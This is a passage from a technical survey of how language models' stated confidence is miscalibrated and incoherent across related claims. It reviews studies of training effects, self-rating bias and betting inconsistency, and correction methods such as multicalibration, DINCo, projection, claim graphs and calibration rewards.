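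One study tested the effect of training by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model, and the second had been further trained on example answers with the same kind of loss. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The experiment varied training directly, but in only one family of models.

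Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the four answer letters on MMLU questions. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the instruction-tuned versions, although tuning raised accuracy by almost four percentage points. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies, raised the ECE to 0.220.

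Developers change many things at once when they tune a model, so this comparison cannot show which change worsened calibration. The RLHF comparison by Matta and colleagues has the same limitation. The training details matter, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that the choice of reward could make a model's stated confidence too high or too low.

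Training of this kind explains wrong totals, because a tuned model that is overconfident on most questions overstates how many it gets right. The theory explains less about incoherence, because it treats each question separately. It also covers only sampled answers to questions that resemble the training text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on common misconceptions.

### Asking about one claim at a time

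A model's token probabilities define a separate distribution for each prompt, covering all the replies the model could write. Two prompts about the same claim can therefore imply inconsistent probabilities for it.

Andrews and Sarkar tested this cause in their experiment on stock returns. When they asked for all 14 probabilities in a single query, incoherence fell almost to zero, and what remained was about as large as rounding would produce. The events were the same, so the way of asking made the difference. 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, so random variation between runs was not the main problem. Adding information did not reliably help, and some extra facts, such as a headline, seemed to make the probabilities less coherent. Filbry and colleagues' comparison of separate and shared conversations is a similar intervention, and it also suggests that the way of asking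 matters.

The form of the question also affects a model's confidence. In tests by Li, He and Li, Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average when they came from separate yes/no questions, but always to 1 when they came from a single question about which label applied.

Coherence of this kind is not evidence of better judgment. If the first number is wrong and the model fits the later ones to it, the error may carry over to them, and the total could be further from the truth than a total of separate answers whose errors partly cancel.

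Asking questions separately removes one safeguard against incoherence, but models differ in how much they depend on it. Potash found very little incoherence in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, even with separate questions.

Asking about one claim at a time also explains why dependence gets ignored. No experiment is needed to show this, because confidences in single claims don't determine their joint probability. Anyone who collects only those confidences has to assume how the errors are related. This doesn't settle whether a model could give the right joint probability if asked. Andrews and Sarkar's single query shows that the probabilities can be made consistent with each other, but not that they describe the dependence correctly.

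### Confidence in a model's own answers

Models usually rate answers they have just given. To test whether this affects the rating, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the same six models a question with one of its four options as the answer, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. They repeated this for all four options, including those the model would not have chosen, and used three readouts.

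| Readout | Extra confidence when the answer is the model's own | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Seven-step scale, "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

This is an intervention, and the effect also appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions. GPT-5.2, a closed model, gave its own answers between 0.076 and 0.222 more confidence on MMLU, depending on the readout. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the two prompts, because they not only placed the answer differently but also referred to it differently, one as "your answer" and the other as "the answer".

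The confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. Across the readouts, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and still about 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Presenting the answers as the model's own therefore accounts for only part of the excess.

These totals are a clear failure of global calibration, because they imply two or three right options per question. They may not be incoherent, though, because each conversation presents a different option as the model's own choice, and that choice can be evidence that the option is right. If someone who knows they get 80% of such questions right were told in four separate conversations that they had picked A, B, C and D respectively, they could sensibly report 80% confidence each time, for a total of 320%. In the experiment, the supposed choices were not evidence of correctness,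 because the researchers had made them. The same problem can arise when a user makes a model defend several competing answers in turn and then compares its confidence in each.

An earlier paper, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), found a related effect on decisions. Models were less likely to change an answer when it was visible in the conversation, even when they received opposing advice.

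### Confidence as a trait of the model

A model may also give similar confidence to almost everything. Lee (2026) studied this in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, using three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the youngest wrote the most formal answer. Six models had to match the answers to the writers and state their confidence in each match.

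The accuracy and average confidence below come from sessions without background information. The correlations also include sessions with three other versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
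| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

The models' average confidence differed widely, but each model's confidence varied little from match to match. DeepSeek's had a standard deviation of only five percentage points. Lee concludes that stated confidence was a far more reliable sign of which model was answering than of whether the answer was correct.

For each set of three matches, DeepSeek's confidences implied 2.6 right answers on average, but it got only 0.7. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident. Its confidences implied 2.0 right answers, and it got 2.8. GPT-5.6 Sol's total of 1.9 was almost exactly right, even though its confidence was useless for telling right matches from wrong ones.

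This evidence comes from three short texts about one topic, which Lee selected because the youngest writer sounds older. Selecting misleading texts can make models look overconfident, just as selecting misleading quiz questions does with people. On a broader set of questions, the same models' confidence might follow correctness much better. The evidence is also correlational. It describes a pattern that produces wrong totals whenever a model's usual confidence differs from its accuracy, but it doesn't explain why each model has its particular level of confidence.

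### Superficial wording

Some of the variation in confidence may come from phrases with little bearing on the answer. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had seven open models reason about 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They then appended "So, the answer is" to the reasoning and measured the probability the model gave to the chosen option. They used a regression to relate this confidence to the phrases of one to five words in the reasoning.

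For one DeepSeek-R1 model, a regression associated phrases such as "answer wait let" with higher confidence and "really stuck" with lower confidence. Most phrases strongly associated with confidence were only weakly associated with accuracy. But "pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream" were also associated with low confidence, which suggests that the regression partly picked out maths questions.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers told each model either to avoid or to use the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence. The table gives the ECE for four of the seven models.

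| Model | No instruction | Avoid the phrases | Use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

Ozaki and colleagues write that, as expected, using phrases meant to raise confidence made models more overconfident. Their figures do not support this for most models, because the ECE fell in five of the seven. In Phi-4 mini, accuracy dropped from 66% to 25% with the phrases. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so average confidence was then at most 38%. Without the phrases, the model had been overconfident, so its average confidence had been above 66%.

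Avoiding the phrases reduced the ECE in most models, but it sometimes changed accuracy too. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, which could explain its lower ECE even if its confidence didn't change. In a more direct test, the researchers left the instructions alone and lowered the probability of the phrases as the model wrote. This reduced the ECE in several models and mostly preserved accuracy. Banning the phrases outright had no consistent benefit.

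These interventions show that changing the reasoning can alter calibration and so make totals wrong. They are weak evidence that particular phrases raise confidence. Wording could also cause incoherence, since related questions lead to different reasoning, but the experiment did not compare related questions.

### Confidence and commitment

Users usually take a stated confidence of 90% to be the probability that an answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it is better understood as the model's readiness to stand by the answer. In his experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. It later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

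Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence was on average better at predicting whether a model would give or withhold an answer than whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. Token confidence showed no such difference. A difference alone would not be surprising, because if a model withholds every answer below some confidence, its confidence will predict that choice perfectly however poorly it predicts correctness.

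Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence explained. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

An ordinary mistake in estimating probability could produce the same result. If a model wrongly assigns an answer a high probability, that probability will lead it to state high confidence and later stand by the answer. The mistaken part of its confidence would then predict whether it keeps the answer, but not whether the answer is correct. The experiments establish that stated confidence contains something unrelated to correctness that carries over into the later choice, but they don't rule out that this is a wrong probability.

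Most of this evidence is correlational, but Kumaran also intervened on Gemma 4's activations. He identified a direction specific to stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with token confidence. Pushing the activations towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely withheld answers to begin with.

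In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had earlier found a similar effect in Gemma 3. However, they derived their direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best option and its probability of abstaining, so the direction may have captured a tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

If a model's stated confidence partly measures its commitment to a claim, the total over a hundred claims partly measures how many it would stand by. That number can be far higher than the number that are true. Kumaran suggests that training may reward models for using confidence to regulate caution and style, without tying it closely to correctness, but his experiments did not test this.

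### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

Models' actions do not always match their confidence either. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they showed each model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% probability should bet on it if the market's probability is 50%.

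The models bet on the side favoured by their own probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most cases. All but one model bet on the right side in every version of a warm-up about a fair coin, so most could handle the arithmetic. The direction of their bets was also stable, staying about 90% correlated when the researchers changed how the models should value gains and losses.

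Seeing the market's probability could be a reason to revise an estimate, but it would not normally justify switching sides. A model that starts at 70% and moves partway towards the market's 50% should make a smaller bet on the same side.

The answers are incoherent because the stated probability and the bet imply different probabilities for the same event. The researchers deliberately changed the task, so the gap between the answers is well established for these older models, but the experiment does not show what causes it. Pal and colleagues consider two explanations. The readouts may miss the belief that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed belief that applies in both settings.

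Better calibration did not reliably bring greater consistency. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.17 across the experiments, which also tested whether models searched for answers when their confidence was low and whether they changed their answers when a user challenged them.

When the researchers told three open models to state a confidence at the end of each answer, the models became more likely to defend answers they had given consistently and to revise the others. On a scale from −1 to 1, this tendency rose by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by agreement among samples, but by only 0.01 when they used token probabilities.

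## Correcting confidence across related claims without retraining

People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't retrain it, but they can correct its confidences after it produces them. The simplest corrections adjust each confidence separately. Others also use the model's confidence in related claims, such as rival answers, negations and consequences.

### Why rescaling cannot restore coherence

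Isotonic regression and similar corrections apply one function to every confidence. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and gives 0.7 to a second claim and 0.4 to its negation. A function *f* that made both pairs coherent would have to satisfy

$$f(0.7)+f(0.6)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0.7)+f(0.4)=1$$

so *f*(0.6) would have to equal *f*(0.4). The correction would erase the difference between the two confidences, along with any information it contained.

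Rescaling also fails to fix confidences that violate an implication. If a model gives 0.6 to "she died in Paris" and 0.5 to "she died in France", any strictly increasing function leaves the first claim with higher confidence than the second, even though the first implies the second.

Adjusting each confidence separately can make a coherent set incoherent. Platt scaling multiplies every confidence's log-odds by one constant and adds another, after fitting both constants to answers already marked right or wrong. Suppose a model gives coherent probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three mutually exclusive answers, one of which must be correct. If Platt scaling halves the log-odds to reduce overconfidence, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33, which add up to 1.23 instead of 1.

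In fact, the only function that keeps every coherent set coherent is the one that changes nothing. Take three answers, exactly one of which is right, with probabilities *p*, *q* and 1 − *p* − *q*. The claim "the first or the second is right" then has probability *p* + *q*. After the correction, the three answers must still add up to 1, and so must this combined claim and the third answer. Therefore

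$$f(p)+f(q)=f(p+q)$$

Among functions with values between 0 and 1, only constant multiples of *p* satisfy this for all *p* and *q*. The probabilities assigned to a claim and its negation must also add up to 1, so the constant is 1.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured how Platt scaling affected the consistency of forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which answered 1,587 questions after searching the news. For each question, another model wrote related ones, including its negation, alternatives that completed the list of possible outcomes, and a chain of events in which each implied the next. Platt scaling increased violations of the rule that probabilities add up to 1 by 28% and violations of implications by 5%. The Brier score also became slightly worse.

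### Multicalibration

A single function also fails when the same confidence means different things in different subjects. Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within each of many groups of answers, and the groups may overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. The basic algorithm needs answers already marked right or wrong, and works as follows:

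1. Round the confidences to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For each combination of group and confidence level, find the gap between confidence and accuracy. Square it and multiply by the share of all answers in that combination.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and replace the confidence of its answers with their accuracy.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is below a chosen limit.

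In the earlier example, a model gives 0.7 to every answer but gets 90% of history questions and 50% of law questions right. The first round raises the history answers to 0.9, and the second lowers the law answers to 0.5. Each round reduces the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, from 0.21 to 0.19 and then to 0.17. A question about the history of law belongs to both groups, so correcting one group can miscalibrate the other. The algorithm still stops eventually, because every round lowers the Brier score on the marked answers, apart from small rounding errors.

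The guarantee is weaker for small groups. If the limit is $\alpha$ and a group contains a share $\mu$ of the answers, the group's average squared gap is below $\alpha/\mu$. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, the typical gap can be as high as 0.14 in a group with half the answers and 0.45 in a group with 5% of them. The guarantee also applies only to questions like those in the marked sample.

Detommaso and colleagues tested four small open models on six question sets. They grouped the questions by clustering similar ones or by having a model answer yes/no questions about each, such as whether it concerned mathematics. The basic algorithm fitted noise in small groups. On MMLU, it lowered the average Brier score from 0.305 to 0.252, but a correction that ignored groups reached 0.230. An improved version, which corrects larger sets of answers at once and stops when error on separate data stops falling, reached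 0.225.

Averaged over 16 MMLU topics, the average squared gap within each topic fell from 0.091 to 0.023 with the improved version. But a two-parameter rescaling that ignored groups reduced it to 0.027, so the groups added little in this test.

Grouping answers by more than topic can improve the correction further. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) also grouped answers by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. After they corrected the confidences of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for topic alone, computer-security answers with a confidence of 70–80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, and 90.6% when it had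 not.

The table gives Brier scores on questions that the researchers had not used to fit the corrections.

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four sets, how the model had reasoned was more useful than what the question was about.

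Multicalibration repairs errors in groups, but it doesn't check whether claims contradict each other. In the earlier example of 100 claims and their negations, every confidence level was calibrated although each pair added up to 1.2 or 0.8. If all those claims are about history, grouping them by subject reveals nothing to correct. Correcting for a group such as "claims whose negation received 0.4" would lower confidence in those claims from 0.8 to 0.6, which makes the pairs coherent. But someone has to think of that group and ask the model about the negations.

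### DINCo: sharing confidence among rival answers

Asking about rival answers can reveal overconfidence without any marked answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, models often give high confidence to several options when they rate each one separately. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use the excess to correct the original confidence. They call their method DINCo, for distractor-normalized coherence:

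1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates rival answers, called distractors. If token probabilities are available, a search finds the rivals that the model is most likely to write. Otherwise the researchers ask the model for a list.
3. In separate prompts, the model gives its confidence in the original answer and in each rival, either as P(True) or as a number.
4. A small second model judges whether the answers imply or contradict one another. Rivals count for less if they repeat each other or are compatible with the original answer.
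5. A program adds up the weighted confidences and, if the total is above 1, divides the original confidence by it.
6. The program averages the result with the share of repeated samples that agree with the original answer.

Let $c_0$ be the original answer, $f(c)$ the confidence in answer *c*, and $w(c)$ the weight of a rival. The fifth step gives

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\ f(c_0)+\sum_{c} w(c)\,f(c)\right)}$$

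Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to "Leeds", 0.8 to "York" and 0.7 to "York, England". The two versions of York each get a weight of one half, so together they count as 0.75. Dividing by the total of 1.65 lowers the confidence in Leeds from 0.9 to about 0.55. If three of five sampled answers are Leeds, the final confidence is the average of 0.55 and 0.60, about 0.57.

The division assumes that a model inflates its confidence in all the rival answers by about the same factor. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that a model with little knowledge of a topic is more likely to accept whatever claim a prompt contains. In 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence in ten candidate answers was higher on average when the model's own answer was wrong. Putting all the candidates in one prompt would hide this warning sign, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a separate prompt for each.

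The table gives ECE and then AUROC for four models. The first two answered TriviaQA questions, and the last two answered the harder SimpleQA questions. Agreement and DINCo each used ten calls.

| Model | P(True) | Agreement | Division only | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.171, 0.853 | 0.097, 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387, 0.720 | 0.233, 0.780 | 0.084, 0.806 | 0.177, 0.835 |
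| GPT-4.1 | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.164, 0.729 | 0.089, 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409, 0.617 | 0.170, 0.748 | 0.105, 0.662 | 0.088, 0.762 |

DINCo improved on both P(True) and agreement in every row of the table. The final averaging step improved discrimination in all four models but doubled the calibration error for Qwen3-1.7B. Agreement across 100 samples from Qwen3-8B still gave worse results than DINCo with ten calls. DINCo loses much of its value without token probabilities, and GPT-4.1's AUROC in that setting was only 0.605.

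Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested whether a model's average confidence in a biography's claims rose with the share of those claims that were true. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.07 when confidence was measured with P(True), 0.47 with agreement and 0.52 with DINCo. For Gemma-3-4B, the correlations were −0.08, 0.63 and 0.72. This comes closer to testing global calibration than a score for single answers does, although the correlation can be high even if average confidence is too high for every biography.

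DINCo adjusts confidence by making rival answers to the same question share one total probability. It does not compare answers to different questions, so the dates in a biography could still contradict one another after the confidence in each has been corrected.

### Questions with several right answers

Confidences in different answers should add up to 1 only if exactly one answer can be right. If a user asks for a painkiller that treats headaches, ibuprofen and paracetamol are both correct. A model that gives 0.9 to each is coherent, but dividing each confidence by their total would lower both to 0.5. DINCo's check for contradictions should prevent this if it classifies the answers as compatible. In general, if exactly *k* of the possible answers are right, the confidences across all possible answers should add up to *k*.

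Agreement between samples has the same problem. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a test of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers, such as "name one person who received this award between these years". As the number of right answers increased from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, but its average confidence, measured by agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.36. Larger models lost more confidence, probably because they knew more of the right answers and alternated between them.

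The researchers' remedy, Semantic Confidence Aggregation, samples several responses, groups those with the same meaning, and adds the token probabilities of the responses in each group. The score is the sum of these group totals, leaving out any below a threshold. If a model gives ibuprofen a probability of 0.5 and paracetamol 0.4, the score is 0.9. If it has no relevant information about a question and gives ten different answers a probability of 0.03 each, the score is 0.3.

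Rescaling the groups so they add up to 1 would remove this difference. When the researchers tried it without a threshold, every question got the same score and AUROC was 0.50.

On the full mixture of questions, Semantic Confidence Aggregation had an AUROC of 0.767, versus 0.753 for agreement. On questions with one right answer, the two were almost equal. AUROC measures only discrimination, although Wang and colleagues describe this result as better calibration. The score is also hard to interpret as the probability that a particular answer is right. If a question has one right answer and the model gives Lyon a probability of 0.5 and Lille 0.4, the score is again 0.9, but a coherent model can't be more than 50% confident in Lyon.

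### The same question in different contexts

An answer that a model knows should survive small changes to the text around the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, they added "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before asking which EP a singer released in 2019. Their score, Cross-Contextual Consistency or C3, compares the model's answers to the original question with its answers after such sentences:

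$$\mathrm{C3}=1-D\big(P_{\text{original}},\,P_{\text{changed}}\big)$$

Here *D* is a distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the added sentences made no difference.

The researchers drew 30 samples in each condition from 16 models. Averaged over the models, C3 had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than agreement on all six question sets. The largest gain was in calibration on SimpleQA, where C3's ECE was 0.166 and agreement's was 0.393. On high-school statistics questions, where many answers were stable but wrong, C3's AUROC was only 0.597, compared with 0.577 for agreement.

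The definition has another weakness. A model that guesses equally among four options, with or without the extra sentence, should get a perfect score because its distribution doesn't change. In samples of 30, chance differences would lower its score somewhat, which may be part of why C3 works in practice.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) scores a belief by how often the model also answers neighbouring questions correctly. This score can expose an isolated fact that the model has memorised without understanding the topic, but computing it requires knowing the correct answers to the neighbouring questions.

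### Projection onto the coherent set

Unlike these methods, projection enforces the logical relations between different claims. It replaces a model's confidences with the nearest coherent set. Suppose claim A implies claim B, and the model gives 0.8 to A and 0.5 to B. The closest pair by squared distance in which A is no more likely than B is 0.65 for both. Since A can't be true while B is false, there are three possible cases: both are true, both are false, or only B is true.

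| What is true | Squared error before | Squared error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.290 | 0.245 | 0.045 |
| B only | 0.890 | 0.545 | 0.345 |
| Neither | 0.890 | 0.845 | 0.045 |

The total error falls in every case, as the theorem of Predd and colleagues guarantees. But if A is true, the error on A alone rises from 0.04 to about 0.12, so someone who only needs to know about A would have done better with the original number.

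Projection can discard information. Confidences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B also become 0.65 and 0.65, so the corrected numbers no longer distinguish the two situations. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that, for squared error, projection lowers calibration loss by at least as much as it lowers the error score, and that any extra reduction equals the information lost when different sets of confidences are merged.

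The method is useful when several models each handle part of a question. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an agent that queried four specialist models about the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026. Each model gave the probability that the company would come from one sector, without being told that the four sectors covered every possibility. Each probability was coherent alone, but they added up to 2.50. Projection would lower each by about 0.375, bringing the total to 1.

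Kotawala proves that when several models each give coherent probabilities, the combined probabilities are guaranteed to be coherent only if no logical rule links questions given to different models. In tests that split 1,876 sets of related questions among four models, the combined probabilities were incoherent in 33–94% of the sets, depending on the kind of relation. Giving the models retrieved information, telling them how the questions were related, and having another model combine the answers all failed to fix the problem or made it worse.

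Projection significantly improved the Brier score for negations, "A and B" and complete lists of outcomes. For "A or B", the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Kotawala attributes this to recorded outcomes that broke the assumed rule. For example, two forecasting questions may look like opposites but have different deadlines, so both can come true. Projection still forces their probabilities to add up to 1, which can increase the error.

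*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) obtained coherent probabilities by imposing the rules of probability on a model's internal representations instead of its stated numbers. The method worked less well for models whose stated judgments were less coherent, which are the models whose users most need it.

### Claim graphs

Projection needs a list of logical rules. Claim-graph methods also try to find the rules, by representing claims as points and linking those that support or contradict each other. BeliefBank (2021) is an early example. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes it as storing a model's answers and using a MaxSAT solver to flip those that clash strongly with others. The solver looks for the combination of true and false values that satisfies as many weighted conditions as possible. BeliefBank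 also adds relevant stored beliefs to later prompts, so a correction can influence new answers.

ConCoRD, published by Eric Mitchell and colleagues in 2022, generates several candidate answers to each question. A second model estimates which candidates are compatible, and a solver selects the best combination. REFLEX, from 2023, prompts a model to give reasons for and against each possible answer, then the reasons behind those, and resolves conflicts in the resulting graph. Both systems mostly select which claims to accept. Wang and Stengel-Eskin list belief-tree propagation among later methods for detecting false claims. It produces a probability instead, treating the model's confidence in each related claim as noisy evidence about whether that claim is true.

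All of these methods rely on true beliefs outweighing false ones, which doesn't always happen. Suppose a model makes three claims about a composer:

- She died in 1890 (confidence 0.95, false).
- She conducted in Vienna in 1895 (0.70, true).
- She taught in Prague in 1898 (0.75, true).

The first claim contradicts the other two. Suppose the penalty for rejecting a claim is the log-odds of its confidence, which gives 2.94, 0.85 and 1.10. The penalty is 2.94 for rejecting the death date but only 1.95 for rejecting both later events, so the solver keeps the false claim and rejects the two true ones. The correction makes the model's beliefs consistent, but all three are now wrong, whereas before it favoured the right side on two of them.

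A method that keeps probabilities could multiply confidences to get a probability for every combination of true and false claims, remove the impossible combinations, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The combination with the 1890 death and no later events gets 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.071. The combinations without that death add up to 0.05. The corrected confidence in the death date is therefore 0.071 / (0.071 + 0.05), or 0.59.

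| Claim | Original | Solver | Multiply and rescale | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in 1890 (false) | 0.95 | Accepted | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Conducted in 1895 (true) | 0.70 | Rejected | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Taught in 1898 (true) | 0.75 | Rejected | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Total squared error | 1.06 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

All three corrections are coherent, but only projection reduces the total error. That reduction comes entirely from the false claim, since projection lowers the confidence in both true claims.

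Adding more claims can reverse the result. If the model also gives 0.75 to "she received a medal in person in 1899", rejecting all three later events carries a total penalty of 3.04, so the solver rejects the death date instead. But if all three events came from one page about a different composer, they should not count as separate evidence.

The links between claims can also be wrong. If a program wrongly marks two true claims as contradictory, a solver has to reject at least one. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) warns that when a language model generates the graph, mistakes in the graph's structure or probabilities can affect every estimate derived from it. In the Confidence Reasoning Graphs of King and colleagues, confidence passes only from the smaller claims to the main one, so a confident but false main claim can't lower confidence in the others.

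*FactCorrector* (2026) uses a graph to correct long texts and approximates the probability of each claim. This calculation took under 0.05 seconds per text, so the arithmetic of a claim graph can be fast. Most of the computation comes from querying models about claims and links. Checking every pair among 100 claims would take 4,950 comparisons and would still miss some contradictions that appear only among three or more claims.

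### Cost and accuracy

The methods differ in how many times they call a model and in whether they need answers already marked right or wrong.

| Method | Model calls | Marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | No extra calls | Yes |
| Multicalibration | None, or a few to sort each question into groups | Yes |
| DINCo | About ten per question | No |
| Semantic Confidence Aggregation | Several samples per question | No, unless tuning the threshold |
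| C3 | 60 per question in the main tests, plus calls to compare answers | No |
| Projection | One per related claim | No |
| Claim graphs | One per claim, plus calls to find claims and links | No |

Answers graded for correctness are expensive to collect, but a few thousand can be used to correct any number of later confidence scores. Methods that don't use graded answers need extra model calls for every question. They also can't detect mistakes that the model makes consistently, and they don't provide a guarantee for whole answers like the one from conformal filtering.

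Making confidences consistent is easier than making them accurate. Yuan and colleagues compared several methods on the same GPT-5.1 forecasts. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
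| Specially trained language model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Projection and the untrained language model both removed every violation, but projection made the forecasts slightly better and the language model made them worse. Averaging ten forecasts improved accuracy more than projection did, even though it used no logical rules. It also removed about half of the violations, which suggests that much of the incoherence was random variation between runs. The Brier score covers only the original questions, so projection's guarantee does not apply to it.

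The best method trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts while leaving GPT-5.1 unchanged. The smaller model received the forecasts for a group of related questions, with the evidence and reasoning behind each. Without the reasoning, the improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as with projection. Logical rules are enough to detect a conflict between forecasts, but usually not to identify which forecast is wrong. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event after finding an official announcement and 0.6 to its negation after finding nothing relevant, projection lowers both to 0.5. A model that reads the reasoning can keep the first forecast and lower the second to 0.4.

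## Training models to give calibrated and coherent confidence

The corrections in the previous section leave the original model unchanged. A developer who can retrain the model can also reward it for accurate confidence, penalize it for contradicting itself, or do both.

### How a proper-score reward works

The simplest reward for accurate confidence is the negative of the Brier score, $-(q-y)^2$, where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest average reward by stating *p*, the probability that the answer is right. This probability depends on the information available to the model. Suppose a model answers seven of ten questions correctly but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its best confidence is 0.7 for all ten, although a model with more information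 could give 1 to the seven right answers and 0 to the others.

A model that reached this optimum on every related question would also be coherent, as long as it used the same information each time. Its confidence in a claim would be the claim's probability given that information, and its confidence in the negation would be 1 minus that probability. But if the wording of a question affects what the model recalls, both confidences can be optimal and still not add up to 1. In the earlier example of 100 claims and their negations, the model could not distinguish the always-true claims from the others when asked about the claims, so 0.8 was its best answer for all of them, but it could distinguish them when asked about the negations.

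Training on only one form of a question doesn't guarantee coherence. If the reward covers "Is A true?" but never "Is A false?", the model can earn the highest possible reward whatever it answers to the second question.

Real training also stops before the optimum, and the Brier score penalizes the remaining contradictions only slightly. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and a model gives it 0.8 and its negation 0.4. Each probability is off by 0.1, which adds a total of 0.02 to the lowest possible expected score of 0.42 for the pair. The model is within 5% of the best possible score even though its two probabilities add up to 1.2.

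### Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer and ignores the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to it. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

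$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 0.1 earns −0.01.

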